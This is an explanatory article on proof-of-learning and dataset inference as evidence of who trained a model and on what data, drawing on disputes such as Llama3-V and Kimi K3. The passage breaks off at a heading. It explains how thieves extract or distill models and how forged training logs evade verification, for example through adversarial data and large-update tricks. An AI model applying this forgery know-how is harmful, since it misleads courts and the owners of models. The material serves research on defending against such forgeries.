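# Proof-of-learning and dataset inference as evidence of who trained a model and on what data

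## What has to be proved, and to whom

Proof-of-learning and dataset inference both produce evidence about where a machine-learning model came from. A proof-of-learning is a log that a developer keeps while training a model, containing saved copies of the model, the order of the data, and the settings. An outsider checks the log by re-running parts of the training. Dataset inference is a statistical test that the owner of a private dataset runs on somebody else's model to find out whether that model learned from the data, directly or through another model. Nicolas Papernot's research group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute published both proposals in 2021.

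A 2024 dispute illustrates what proof-of-learning and dataset inference are for. On May 29, three developers, two of them Stanford students, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Its structure and code turned out to be nearly the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. ModelBest then reported stronger evidence, which came from data it had never released. Its staff had spent months scanning and labelling characters from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Llama3-V could read those characters and made the same mistakes on them as ModelBest's own model, according to ECNS's *Model Best CEO calls for 'openness, cooperation, trust' following Stanford plagiary scandal* (2024).

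The two students apologised within days. Zhu and Zhao reported in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (2024) that the students had asked the third developer, who wrote the code, for "proof of originality" and the training code, and had received no answer. A proof-of-learning supplies roughly what the students asked for. ModelBest's check was an improvised dataset inference. It was persuasive, but nobody had worked out how often an unrelated model would make the same errors.

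### Three claims that get confused

People in disputes like this one confuse three claims: "I trained this model", "that model derives from mine", and "this data was (or was not) used". Different people make each claim, and a mistake about each does different harm.

A developer who claims to have trained a model is the prover, and whoever checks the claim is the verifier. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the verifier is either a legal body settling an ownership dispute or a model owner who has outsourced training to untrusted machines and wants to know whether they did the work.

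Governments have since taken on the role. South Korea's science ministry runs a contest to build a national AI model, and it looks for random starting weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and a training history that it can trace from end to end, KoreaTechDesk reported. Ten outside specialists read the teams' training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, whose vision encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen model. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University disagreed with the rule, telling DigitalToday that the right to modify and run a model matters more than whether its builder started from nothing. Either way, a prover has to say which weights the claim covers.

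The verifier of this claim sees the final weights, the data and as much of the log as the prover hands over. The worst error is accepting a spoof, a proof that passes the check but took less computation to make than honest training. If a thief can make one for a stolen model, the court has two proofs that pass the check for the same weights, and the real owner's proof can't establish who trained them. Rejecting an honest prover is also bad, but that prover can usually supply more of the log.

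The accusation that one model derives from another doesn't always come from the original model's owner. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that another entry in the Korean contest, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was a reworked version of GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that keep values in a steady range between layers. He found a cosine similarity of 96.8%, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

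Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day by presenting training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. According to DigitalToday, he argued that unrelated language models routinely score that high on LayerNorm. This was a good argument, because a similarity score means little until someone has computed the same score for models known to be independent. He also pointed out that LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004% of the model and took this to show that the rest was different, but the size of the part Ko compared is not evidence about the rest. Ko apologised for going public "without more rigorously verifying the basis", DigitalToday reported, and Upstage went through to the next round.

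So the serious error for this claim is the false positive, where an independent model is wrongly declared a copy. The stakes have since risen. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Days earlier the US Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions if proof of such copying emerged, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). Kratsios said the government had information, but researchers cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

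Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a decent argument against K3 being a copy from the ground up, but a weaker one against a late round of training on Fable's answers. By autumn OpenAI had made a similar allegation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

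Verifiers of derivation claims have different levels of access to the suspect model (the one alleged to derive from the owner's). Anyone can query the model if it has a public interface, but its weights are available only if the developer has released them or a court orders their disclosure.

Claims about data mostly come from rights holders. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). Two publishers and a group of authors have since brought three suits over the use of books to train Grok, as reported in Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The rights holder has the disputed text but can usually only query the model. With settlements this large, a test that wrongly concludes the model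 was trained on that text could ruin the developer.

The developer makes the negative claim, "this data was not used", perhaps to a regulator or a client. The verifier's worst mistake is to believe this claim when it is false. The claim is also the hardest to check, because a developer can leave a file off the list of training data.

### How training turns data into weights

Why a training record is worth anything depends on how training works. Nearly all modern models learn by some variant of stochastic gradient descent. The model starts with random weights, *W*₀. At each step the training program draws a small random batch of examples, runs the model on them, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Finally it moves all the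 weights a little the opposite way:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the weights after *t* steps, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss over the next batch, evaluated at $W_t$. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and 200 epochs take 100,000 steps.

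Training on the same examples with the same code can produce different weights if the order of the examples changes. For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and predicts *w* times *x*, with squared error as the loss, a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting value of *w* = 1. For the example *x* = 2 with correct answer 6, the prediction is 2 and the gradient is −16, so *w* moves to 1.8. A second step, on *x* = 1 with correct answer 5, moves *w* to 2.12. If the model starts again from *w* = 1 and sees the two examples in the opposite order, *w* ends at 2.04.

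A training record has to include the data order, which is the exact sequence of batches. Programs usually generate both the order and the starting weights from a random seed, a number that determines a pseudo-random generator's output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through the run.

Two training runs with the same seed often don't match exactly, because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes the order of an addition matter. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, since each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, and 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips and software split them differently. The discrepancy in one step is tiny, but the next gradient depends on the slightly different weights, so the runs drift apart.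 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) note in their blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* that the same start and the same batch order can give vastly different final weights on different processors.

Because of this noise, nobody can guess the intermediate weights of a run without having done it, so whoever holds them has something that a thief with only the final model lacks. The noise also prevents a verifier who repeats the run from getting the same numbers, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

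### How a model gets copied

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) sorts thefts by what the thief has access to. A thief who gets the weights, from an insider or from a release that forbids commercial use, can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a little more data, and present it as new. A thief who gets the training dataset can train a new model from scratch. A thief who can only query the model can use model extraction, which means sending in many inputs, collecting the answers, and training another model to reproduce them. These inputs can be public or synthetic, so the thief doesn't need the owner's data.

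Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that extraction now happens on an industrial scale. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

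Anthropic made these attributions from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators visible on its own side of the interface. These are good evidence of who asked the questions, but someone would have to examine a particular released model to determine whether the answers were used to train it and how much they contributed.

The routes also show why the three claims must be kept separate. A thief who takes a dataset and trains on it from scratch has trained the resulting model, and can produce a genuine log of every step. So can someone who trains on answers extracted from an interface. In both cases, the thief can truthfully claim to have trained the model, and the victim can truthfully claim that it derives from their data or model. A proof-of-learning establishes who did the computing, so it won't expose a thief who did the training unless the verifier also asks where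 the data came from.

### Some terms from statistics and cryptography

A watermark is a behaviour, such as odd answers to secret trigger inputs, that an owner trains into a model so they can recognise copies later. Membership inference means guessing whether one example was in a model's training set. Dataset inference combines weak signals of this kind from many examples.

In this setting, a hypothesis test starts by assuming that the suspect model is independent and measures how poorly the observations fit that assumption. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption is true. People in courtrooms tend to misread it as the probability that the suspect is innocent. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that a test wrongly flags, so at a rate of 1%, a test run on 200 independent models will wrongly flag two of them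 on average. Maini and colleagues build a limit on this rate into their definition of dataset inference. The owner either proves use of the data with a false positive rate below a chosen level or gets an inconclusive result, so the test cannot clear a suspect.

A commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data or weights without revealing them. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed at all. This shows that the file existed by the time the fingerprint was published, but not that its contents are genuine.

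### Where the two proposals came from

Both proposals grew out of dissatisfaction with watermarks, which were the standard response to model theft. An owner has to change the training process to insert a watermark, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and a thief can often weaken or remove it. Maini and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that the trigger inputs don't resemble ordinary data, so a copy made by extraction may never learn the response to them. They argue that every copy does carry over knowledge from the original training set. Jia and colleagues instead looked for evidence in the training run, and asked only that the developer keep a log, with no change to the model or the way it learns.

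Later researchers added two tools that appear in the table below. A proof-of-training-data is a protocol that lets a model's trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else.

| Claim | Methods that address it | What the verifier works from |
|---|---|---|
| "I trained this model" | Proof-of-learning; zero-knowledge proof of training | The training log, data and final weights; with a zero-knowledge proof, only commitments to them |
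| "That model derives from mine" | Watermark; dataset inference | The suspect model's interface or weights, plus the owner's triggers or training data |
| "This data was used" | Dataset inference; membership inference for single examples | The disputed data, comparable unused data, and the model's interface or weights |
| "This data was not used" | Proof-of-training-data | The full training record and commitments to the data |

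## Recording a training run and checking the record

A developer who wants a proof-of-learning has to start recording it when training begins. Jia and colleagues define the proof as four lists, each with a place for every training step. The first holds the model's weights, the second the indices of the examples in each batch, the third cryptographic signatures of those examples, and the fourth settings such as the learning rate, loss function and optimiser (the variant of gradient descent in use). The extra work is mostly saving files, and developers usually save checkpoints anyway in case a machine crashes.

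Weights take up by far the most space, so the prover saves them only at every *k*-th step, where *k* is the checkpointing interval. The prover adds an entry to each of the other three lists at every step, because the verifier needs those entries to repeat the steps between two checkpoints.

The log has to cover everything that affects the next training step. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous updates to each new one, so nobody can resume such a run from the weights alone. The code that Jia and colleagues released therefore saves the optimiser's state with every checkpoint, but it has other gaps that anyone copying it should fix. It crops and flips the training images at random without storing those choices or fixing a seed for them, so a re-run uses slightly different pictures. *SciCheck* (2026), a newer scheme that also re-runs parts of the training, fixes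 this by storing the state of the random image changes with each checkpoint. Jia and colleagues' code also computes a single fingerprint for the whole dataset and leaves out the labels, so a prover could relabel every picture without changing the fingerprint. Each image enters the fingerprint only in the abbreviated form in which NumPy prints large arrays, which for a 32-by-32 colour image includes just 108 of its 3,072 numbers.

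When training ends, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs the result with their own private key. The prover then publishes the log, or just its signature, with a timestamp, so a thief who obtains the log later can't claim to have published it first. The data signatures guard against a prover who publishes an invented sequence of weights and then searches for data that seems to produce it.

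A prover with private data can publish only the signatures and hand over the examples if a dispute arises. The encryption step is harder to arrange, because a developer rarely knows at the time of training which court or regulator will want the log. Publishing only the signature avoids that problem, provided the developer keeps the log safe.

### The check, step by step

The verifier then does the following:

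1. Check the prover's signature and the date, and decrypt the log.
2. Test whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. If the prover started from an existing model, demand a valid proof for that model.
3. In each epoch, measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and pick out the *Q* largest moves.
4. For each of these, get the batches from the prover, compare them with their signatures, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the *k* steps.
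5. Measure the distance between the result and the next checkpoint in the log. This is the reproduction error. If it exceeds the tolerance δ in even one case, reject the proof.

The distance is usually ℓ2, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two sets of weights. Each re-run starts from a logged checkpoint, so small errors in one segment don't carry over into the next.

Checking only the largest moves saves work, and Jia and colleagues also meant it to catch a particular forgery. A thief briefly trains a new model from a random start, fine-tunes the stolen model for an epoch, and joins the two logs. Every step in the combined log is genuine except the jump from the new model to the stolen one. When Jia and colleagues built such proofs, the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and much larger than any genuine update. With *k* = 1 and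 *Q* = 1, the verifier catches it by re-running 200 steps, one for each epoch. If the verifier picked 200 steps at random, the chance of including the jump would be 1 in 390.

A thief who knows *Q* can evade this check by training with a huge learning rate for a few steps in every epoch. This produces *Q* large but genuine updates, and the verifier will check only those. Jia and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a larger *Q*, extra random checks, or tests of the model's accuracy during training, since such large updates would probably ruin it.

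*SciCheck* replaces the ranking with random sampling. The prover commits to an epoch's checkpoints before the verifier draws segments at random, so the prover can't prepare for the draw. This works well against a forgery that covers much of the log. If a tenth of the segments are false, 44 random draws will find at least one with 99% probability. A single jump is much harder to catch, because with one false segment among 6,500, the verifier would have to draw 3,250 for an even chance of finding it. A careful verifier would check a few of the largest moves and a random sample of the rest.

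### Where the starting weights came from

A thief could also avoid the jump by training the stolen model for a few more steps, keeping a genuine log of them, and claiming that the run began from an unusually lucky set of random weights. The verifier therefore has to examine the starting weights.

Developers normally draw the starting weights from one of a few standard distributions, which depend on the size of each layer. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier used in Jia and colleagues' experiments, a layer whose units each take in 144 numbers starts from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.118. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the starting weights in the log fit the distribution the prover claims. For each layer, it compares the share of weights below every value with the share the distribution predicts, then converts the largest gap into a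 p-value. The starting weights fail the check if any layer's p-value is below 0.01. The prover has to name a distribution from a public list, since otherwise a thief could invent one to fit the stolen weights.

The test is very sensitive to training, so a thief can't pass off even a barely trained model as a random start. Jia and colleagues found that the weights of ResNet-20 failed the test after an average of 7 training steps, when the model classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The weights of ResNet-50, a larger model, failed after an average of 1 step.

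The threshold is too strict for honest provers, though. ResNet-20 has 20 layers of weights, and if each has a 1% chance of failing by accident, about 18% of honest provers will have at least one layer fail. Jia and colleagues recommend correcting the threshold for multiple tests only where the layers' starting weights depend on one another, but the chance of an accidental failure also grows with the number of layers when they are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of layers, to 0.0005, would reduce the share of honest provers who fail to about 1%. This should barely weaken the test's ability to detect trained weights, because their p-values fall almost to zero within a few training steps.

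Passing the initialization test means only that the starting weights look randomly drawn. Someone who steals a model can later draw random starting weights that pass, so the rest of the check has to show that no real training connects those weights to the stolen model.

Many developers train an existing model further because this is cheaper than starting from random weights. The prover then has to supply an earlier proof for the starting weights, which may itself depend on another proof. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a record of proofs that have already passed, so a widely used base model needs checking only once. Under this rule, Naver Cloud could still have claimed the training it did itself, but it would have needed a proof from Alibaba for the Qwen weights in its vision encoder. The prover can't complete the chain if the developer of any base model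 in it kept no log.

Long chains also make honest provers more likely to fail verification. The probability that a whole chain passes is the product of its links' probabilities, so if each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of four passes about 81% of the time.

### How closely an honest run can be repeated

The tolerance has to allow for the rounding noise that makes two runs on the same data diverge. To measure this noise, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Both models trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

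A raw distance between two sets of weights means little on its own, so Jia and colleagues divided it by a reference distance, *d*<sub>ref</sub>. This is the average distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts and batch orders. In ℓ2 it was 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. A normalised error near 0 means that the re-run almost exactly reproduced the logged checkpoint, and an error near 1 means that the two are about as far apart as two separately trained models. The table gives the largest normalised errors, with the ResNet-50 figures taken from the web version of their paper.

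| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (*k* = 1) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole run does not work as a check. Even with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, the second ResNet-20 ended up almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would. But single steps can be reproduced to within one or two thousandths of the reference distance, so the procedure compares the run piece by piece.

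The last row shows the results when the experimenters restricted the software to deterministic operations, which give the same result every time. The error fell by about two fifths for ResNet-20 but not at all for ResNet-50, probably because the noise in the larger model came from a source that this setting didn't control. Deterministic operations also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, saving a checkpoint once an epoch gave a smaller error with no loss of speed or accuracy. Later work on exact replay removed much more of the noise.

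With *k* = 12, the learning rate had no significant effect on the error until it reached 1, where training becomes unstable and a tiny difference can lead to very different weights.

Some of the measured error may have been avoidable. Jia and colleagues attribute the error to hardware and low-level software, but if they ran the experiments with the code they released, the unrecorded crops and flips contributed too. In that case, logging the crops and flips should allow a tighter tolerance than one based on these figures.

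### Choosing *k*, δ and *Q*

A larger *k* saves storage, since the number of checkpoints is the total number of steps divided by *k*. But noise then builds up over more steps, so the verifier has to accept a larger error. Checking each update also takes longer, because the verifier has to repeat *k* steps. The next table shows these effects for the ResNet-20 run when the verifier checks only the largest update in each epoch (*Q* = 1). The worked example below explains the formula used in the last column.

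| *k* | Checkpoints | Storage for weights | Steps to re-run | Share of the data shown to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 3% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.8 GB | 26% | practically all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | all |

The last row shows the verifier's workload under the common practice of saving one checkpoint per epoch. Each epoch then contains only one update, so checking the largest update in every epoch requires repeating all of the training. A shorter interval uses more of the prover's disk space but reduces the verifier's computation and keeps more of the data private.

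Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the verifier should choose *k*, because a prover who can pick a large *k* can obtain a loose tolerance. This is right in principle but awkward in practice. The prover has to settle on an interval before the first training step, perhaps years before anyone contests the model, so a published standard would have to fix it in advance. Jia and colleagues had already suggested that the law could prescribe δ and *Q*.

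The tolerance δ has to be above the largest error in an honest log and far below *d*<sub>ref</sub>. Jia and colleagues give varying advice on where to set it within that range. In their blog post, they set δ two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models, which would be about 0.7 for ResNet-20. In their paper, they suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb. The default in their code is 10, or 14% of *d*<sub>ref</sub>, although it is paired with a default *k* of 100.

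The rule of thumb is dangerous because, if δ is as large as an honest update, the verifier will accept two checkpoints with hardly any training between them. The re-run will move the weights by no more than δ, so it will still count as a match.

Setting δ too low is also a problem, because the verifier rejects the whole proof if a single re-run fails. The probability of acceptance is again a product, this time over all the re-runs. If the verifier does 1,000 re-runs and each has a 99.9% chance of passing, an honest log will pass only 37% of the time. The verifier therefore has to set δ by the largest error that honest re-runs produce, rather than the average.

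A better way to choose it is to measure the errors of a run that the verifier knows to be honest. In *SciCheck* the verifier re-executes segments of a run of their own and computes a relative error for each:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{w}_i - w'_i \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}_i - w_i \rVert}$$

Here $w_i$ is the checkpoint at the start of segment *i*, $w'_i$ is the logged checkpoint at its end, and $\hat{w}_i$ is the end point the verifier reaches by re-running it. The tolerance is the largest of these errors multiplied by a safety margin, with a fixed minimum. If an honest re-run moves the weights by 2 and lands 0.1 away from the log, the relative error is 0.05. If the log shows no movement, the error is 1 however small the updates are, which avoids the problem with the rule of thumb. The safety margin still has to cover any difference between the verifier's hardware and the prover's, which can't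 be measured by a run on the verifier's machines alone.

The verifier re-runs *E* × *Q* × *k* steps, where *E* is the number of epochs, so doubling *Q* doubles the work. In the blog post, Jia and colleagues reported that checking one or two updates per epoch was enough to expose the forgeries they had tried. That set was small, and all of it came from the people who designed the check.

### A worked example

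In the ResNet-20 run with *k* = 12 and *Q* = 5, the prover saves 78,000 / 12 = 6,500 checkpoints. The model has about 270,000 weights of four bytes each, so a checkpoint takes about 1 MB and the log about 7 GB. Saving the momentum as well doubles the log's size, but storing each number in two bytes instead of four brings it back to about 7 GB, with very little effect on the error. The log also lists the indices of the examples in each batch, roughly ten million in total. The prover must also keep the dataset, which is only about 150 MB.

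An epoch contains 390 / 12 = 32.5 segments on average, and the verifier re-runs the five in which the weights changed most. Over 200 epochs, it re-runs 5 × 12 × 200 = 12,000 steps, or 15% of the training.

One might hope that the verifier would then see about 15% of the data, but each epoch goes through all of it in a new order. Jia and colleagues treat every example as equally likely to fall in the re-run part of an epoch, with probability *Qk*/*S*, where *S* is the number of steps per epoch. The probability that the verifier sees a given example at least once is

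$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

Here *Qk*/*S* is 60/390, or about 0.154. The verifier has seen 81% of the examples after 10 epochs and 99% after 28. After 200 epochs, the expected number of unseen examples, out of 50,000, is far below one. A prover who agrees to have 15% of the training steps checked therefore reveals practically the whole dataset.

Having to show training data to a verifier may rule the method out for a company whose data is its main asset, or for a hospital with patient records. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that privacy law may forbid provers to share sensitive data. Jia and colleagues mention secure multi-party computation as a way round this. It lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, but it requires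 considerable computation. Training that goes through the data only once (*E* = 1) reveals much less of it, and the formula then gives 15% of the data for a 15% check.

Storage grows with the number of weights. ResNet-50 has about 24 million, so the same schedule would take about 600 GB. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 200 GB per checkpoint, and 6,500 checkpoints would take 1.3 million GB. That is too much to keep for a possible lawsuit, so large models need a much longer interval between checkpoints, and δ or the number of re-run steps has to rise with it.

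Jia and colleagues considered storing only hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights to save space. They decided against it because the verifier's re-run never matches the log exactly, and even a tiny difference in the weights gives a completely different hash. In *SciCheck*, the prover publishes a single hash for all of an epoch's checkpoints and later reveals only the ones that the verifier draws. The verifier uses the hash to confirm that the prover hasn't altered those checkpoints, then measures how far their weights are from those of the re-run. This greatly reduces what the prover has to publish and send, but the prover must still be able to produce any checkpoint on demand.

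### Why forging a log was supposed to be expensive

The check is useful only if forging a log takes at least as much work as producing an honest one. Jia and colleagues assume that a thief has the final weights, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and the training data, but lacks the randomness of the original run, which includes the batch order, the starting weights and the hardware noise.

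Their first argument concerns entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to specify the outcome of a random process. They add the hardware noise, $z_t$, to the formula for a training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g_t + z_t$$

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" assumes that the noise $z_t$ is independent and identically distributed across training steps. If the batches are fixed, then once the weights $W_t$ are known, the only uncertainty about $W_{t+1}$ comes from $z_t$. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, so the total grows linearly with the number of steps and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise contributed just one bit per step, the ResNet-20 run could have taken any of 2<sup>78,000</sup> paths.

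It follows that a thief can't reproduce the owner's log by training again. The error of 0.955 for a repeated run supports this conclusion. But the thief doesn't need the owner's log. Any log that ends in the stolen weights and passes the check is enough, and the check is designed to ignore differences smaller than δ. Jia and colleagues hoped that better random number generators would make checking easier by removing most of the noise, but their entropy theorem depends on that noise. Without it, the thief would still have to guess the starting weights and the batch order.

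The second argument deals with thieves who work backwards from the final weights. To find the weights before the last step, the thief has to solve

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

for $W_{t-1}$, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The unknown weights appear twice, once on their own and once inside the gradient. In the one-weight model from the previous section this is no obstacle. For the example *x* = 2 with answer 6, a step takes *w* to 0.6*w* + 1.2, so a thief who knows that the step ended at 1.8 can calculate that it began at (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.6 = 1.

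A deep network has no such formula. The thief has to guess a value for $W_{t-1}$, compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is and guess again. Confirming even a correct first guess takes one gradient computation, which is most of the computation in an ordinary training step. So undoing 78,000 steps in this way takes at least as much computation as training for 78,000 steps.

Experiments supported this. On LeNet5, a very small network for reading handwritten digits, inverting 50 steps took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. Taking fewer, larger steps backwards would save the thief work, but the errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. When Jia and colleagues inverted 50 steps of the ResNet models, the resulting starting weights also failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a wide margin.

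Whether the inverted steps fail verification depends on the tolerance δ. Their normalised error was 0.048 for ResNet-20, against 0.001 for honest single steps. A tolerance of 0.01, as in the blog post, would reject them. The code's default of 10 corresponds to a normalised error of 0.14, so a verifier who kept that default for *k* = 1 would accept them.

A thief could instead train forwards and pull the weights towards the stolen ones by adding a penalty to the loss for distance from them. The verifier would see the penalty in the settings, and computing it requires the final weights, which an honest trainer wouldn't have yet. Jia and colleagues also showed that the thief can't use the usual gradient methods to hide this pull in doctored training data, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data and its gradient with respect to the data is therefore zero.

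None of this proves the scheme secure. Jia and colleagues present the claim about inversion as a conjecture, and it covers only numerical methods that search for the earlier weights step by step. Fang and colleagues, who include most of the original team, later spelled out the scheme's assumptions. The first is that the noise behaves the same way throughout training, so one fixed δ suits every step. The second is that the *Q* largest updates represent the rest, so if those are valid, the others are too. The third is that knowing the final weights doesn't reduce the computation needed to construct a valid log that leads to them. They showed that proving the third assumption would require answering open questions about how deep networks learn.

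There is some evidence for the third assumption. Fang and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and compared the final weights. The distance between two ResNet-20s averaged 71.5, while the length of the weight vector was about 55.5. A forger won't arrive at a stolen model's weights by luck, and so has to use them somehow. The first two assumptions turned out to be weak. Within about a year, researchers had used a small fraction of the computation needed for training to forge logs that passed the check. In 2025, Chang and colleagues wrote that this weakness in schemes based on re-running training still hadn't been fixed.

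The argument requires fewer assumptions when the verifier is a model owner who has hired someone else's machines. The worker has no finished model from which to fabricate a training record, and the owner already has the data, so checking the record doesn't expose it to anyone new. If the tolerance is loose, the worker could still avoid most of the training by returning weights that have barely changed.

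### What a valid record leaves open

A company could send millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. The training log would correctly record random initial weights and the batches the company used, and each segment would re-run within the tolerance. The log would pass verification, as it should, because the company did train the model.

Jia and colleagues say that a proof-of-learning can't connect a model to a copy made by extraction, and can't prevent extraction. But they also list distillation among the ways to forge a proof, and they define a forgery as dishonest if it takes less computation than the original training. A distilled copy that performs as well as the original and took less computation to train fits that definition. Yet no step in the procedure would reject the copy's training log, because the verifier never compares the computation used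 to train one model with what someone else used to train another.

If the company with the copy claims that it also built the original, the original's owner can still respond with a dated log of that model's training. But the log can't support the owner's accusation that the other model is a copy.

The copy's own training log might show whether it was trained on another model's answers, because the log has to identify the training data and the verifier can ask to see the batches. Answers that came from another company's model may contain its name, its usual phrasing or its mistakes. In the dispute over Kimi K3, a log of the late stages of training would let a verifier search for Fable's answers, which is a much better test than arguing about release dates. The search would be possible only if Moonshot agreed to hand over the log or a court ordered it to. A developer who expected such a search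 could also have another model rewrite the answers before training on them.

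## How forged records passed the check, and what tightened it

About five months after Jia and colleagues published their scheme, a group at Zhejiang University forged logs that passed the check, in less time than honest training takes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, adapted the idea of adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. Zhang's group made similar changes to training images, but chose them for their effect on the model's weights. When the verifier re-ran the logged steps, the resulting weights were close enough to the logged checkpoint to pass, even though no real training had produced that checkpoint.

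One of their attacks tried to reach the stolen weights in a single step, and it failed. On CIFAR-10 the forged log had a normalised error of 0.28, against 0.033 for an honest log that took about as long to make. The Toronto group couldn't get this attack to converge at all. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which limits the updates that any batch can produce. This is a better explanation than the one Fang and colleagues gave, which was that one CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers while the forger has to control 270,000 weights. A batch of 128 images has 393,216 numbers.

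The attacks that worked kept neighbouring checkpoints within δ of each other, so the altered images only had to keep the model almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, these forged logs had smaller errors than genuine ones. They also took less computation to produce if they covered no more than about 4,000 steps, or 6,000 in a faster version of the attack. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a verifier couldn't catch them by demanding a minimum number of steps. That holds for their test on ten ImageNet classes, where a forgery could claim 18,000 steps and still take less computation than the genuine run of 20,200. It doesn't hold for CIFAR-10, because the genuine run took 78,000 steps and a log of 6,000 would look odd.

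Other safeguards did worse. Jia and colleagues had suggested testing the model's accuracy at intermediate checkpoints, but the forged checkpoints improved at about the same pace as genuine ones. The attack also worked when the forger's images didn't overlap with the owner's, so comparing the two datasets wouldn't have exposed it.

Fang, Jia and colleagues in the Toronto group replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They objected that Zhang's group had let the forger choose the checkpointing interval. On CIFAR-100 the forger used *k* = 100 with a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between two separately trained models. With *k* = 10 the attack failed. They also noted that even the errors for honest records in Zhang's paper were about a tenth the size of their own, and suggested that Zhang's group had trained and verified on the same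 machine.

The objection about *k* is fair, since the verifier should set it. But storage costs push the developers of large models towards long intervals, so they would most likely want the loose setting. The blog post also said that the remaining problems were easy to solve if provers published hashes of their data rather than the data. But the group's next paper described a forgery that needs no real training data.

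### One tolerance for every step

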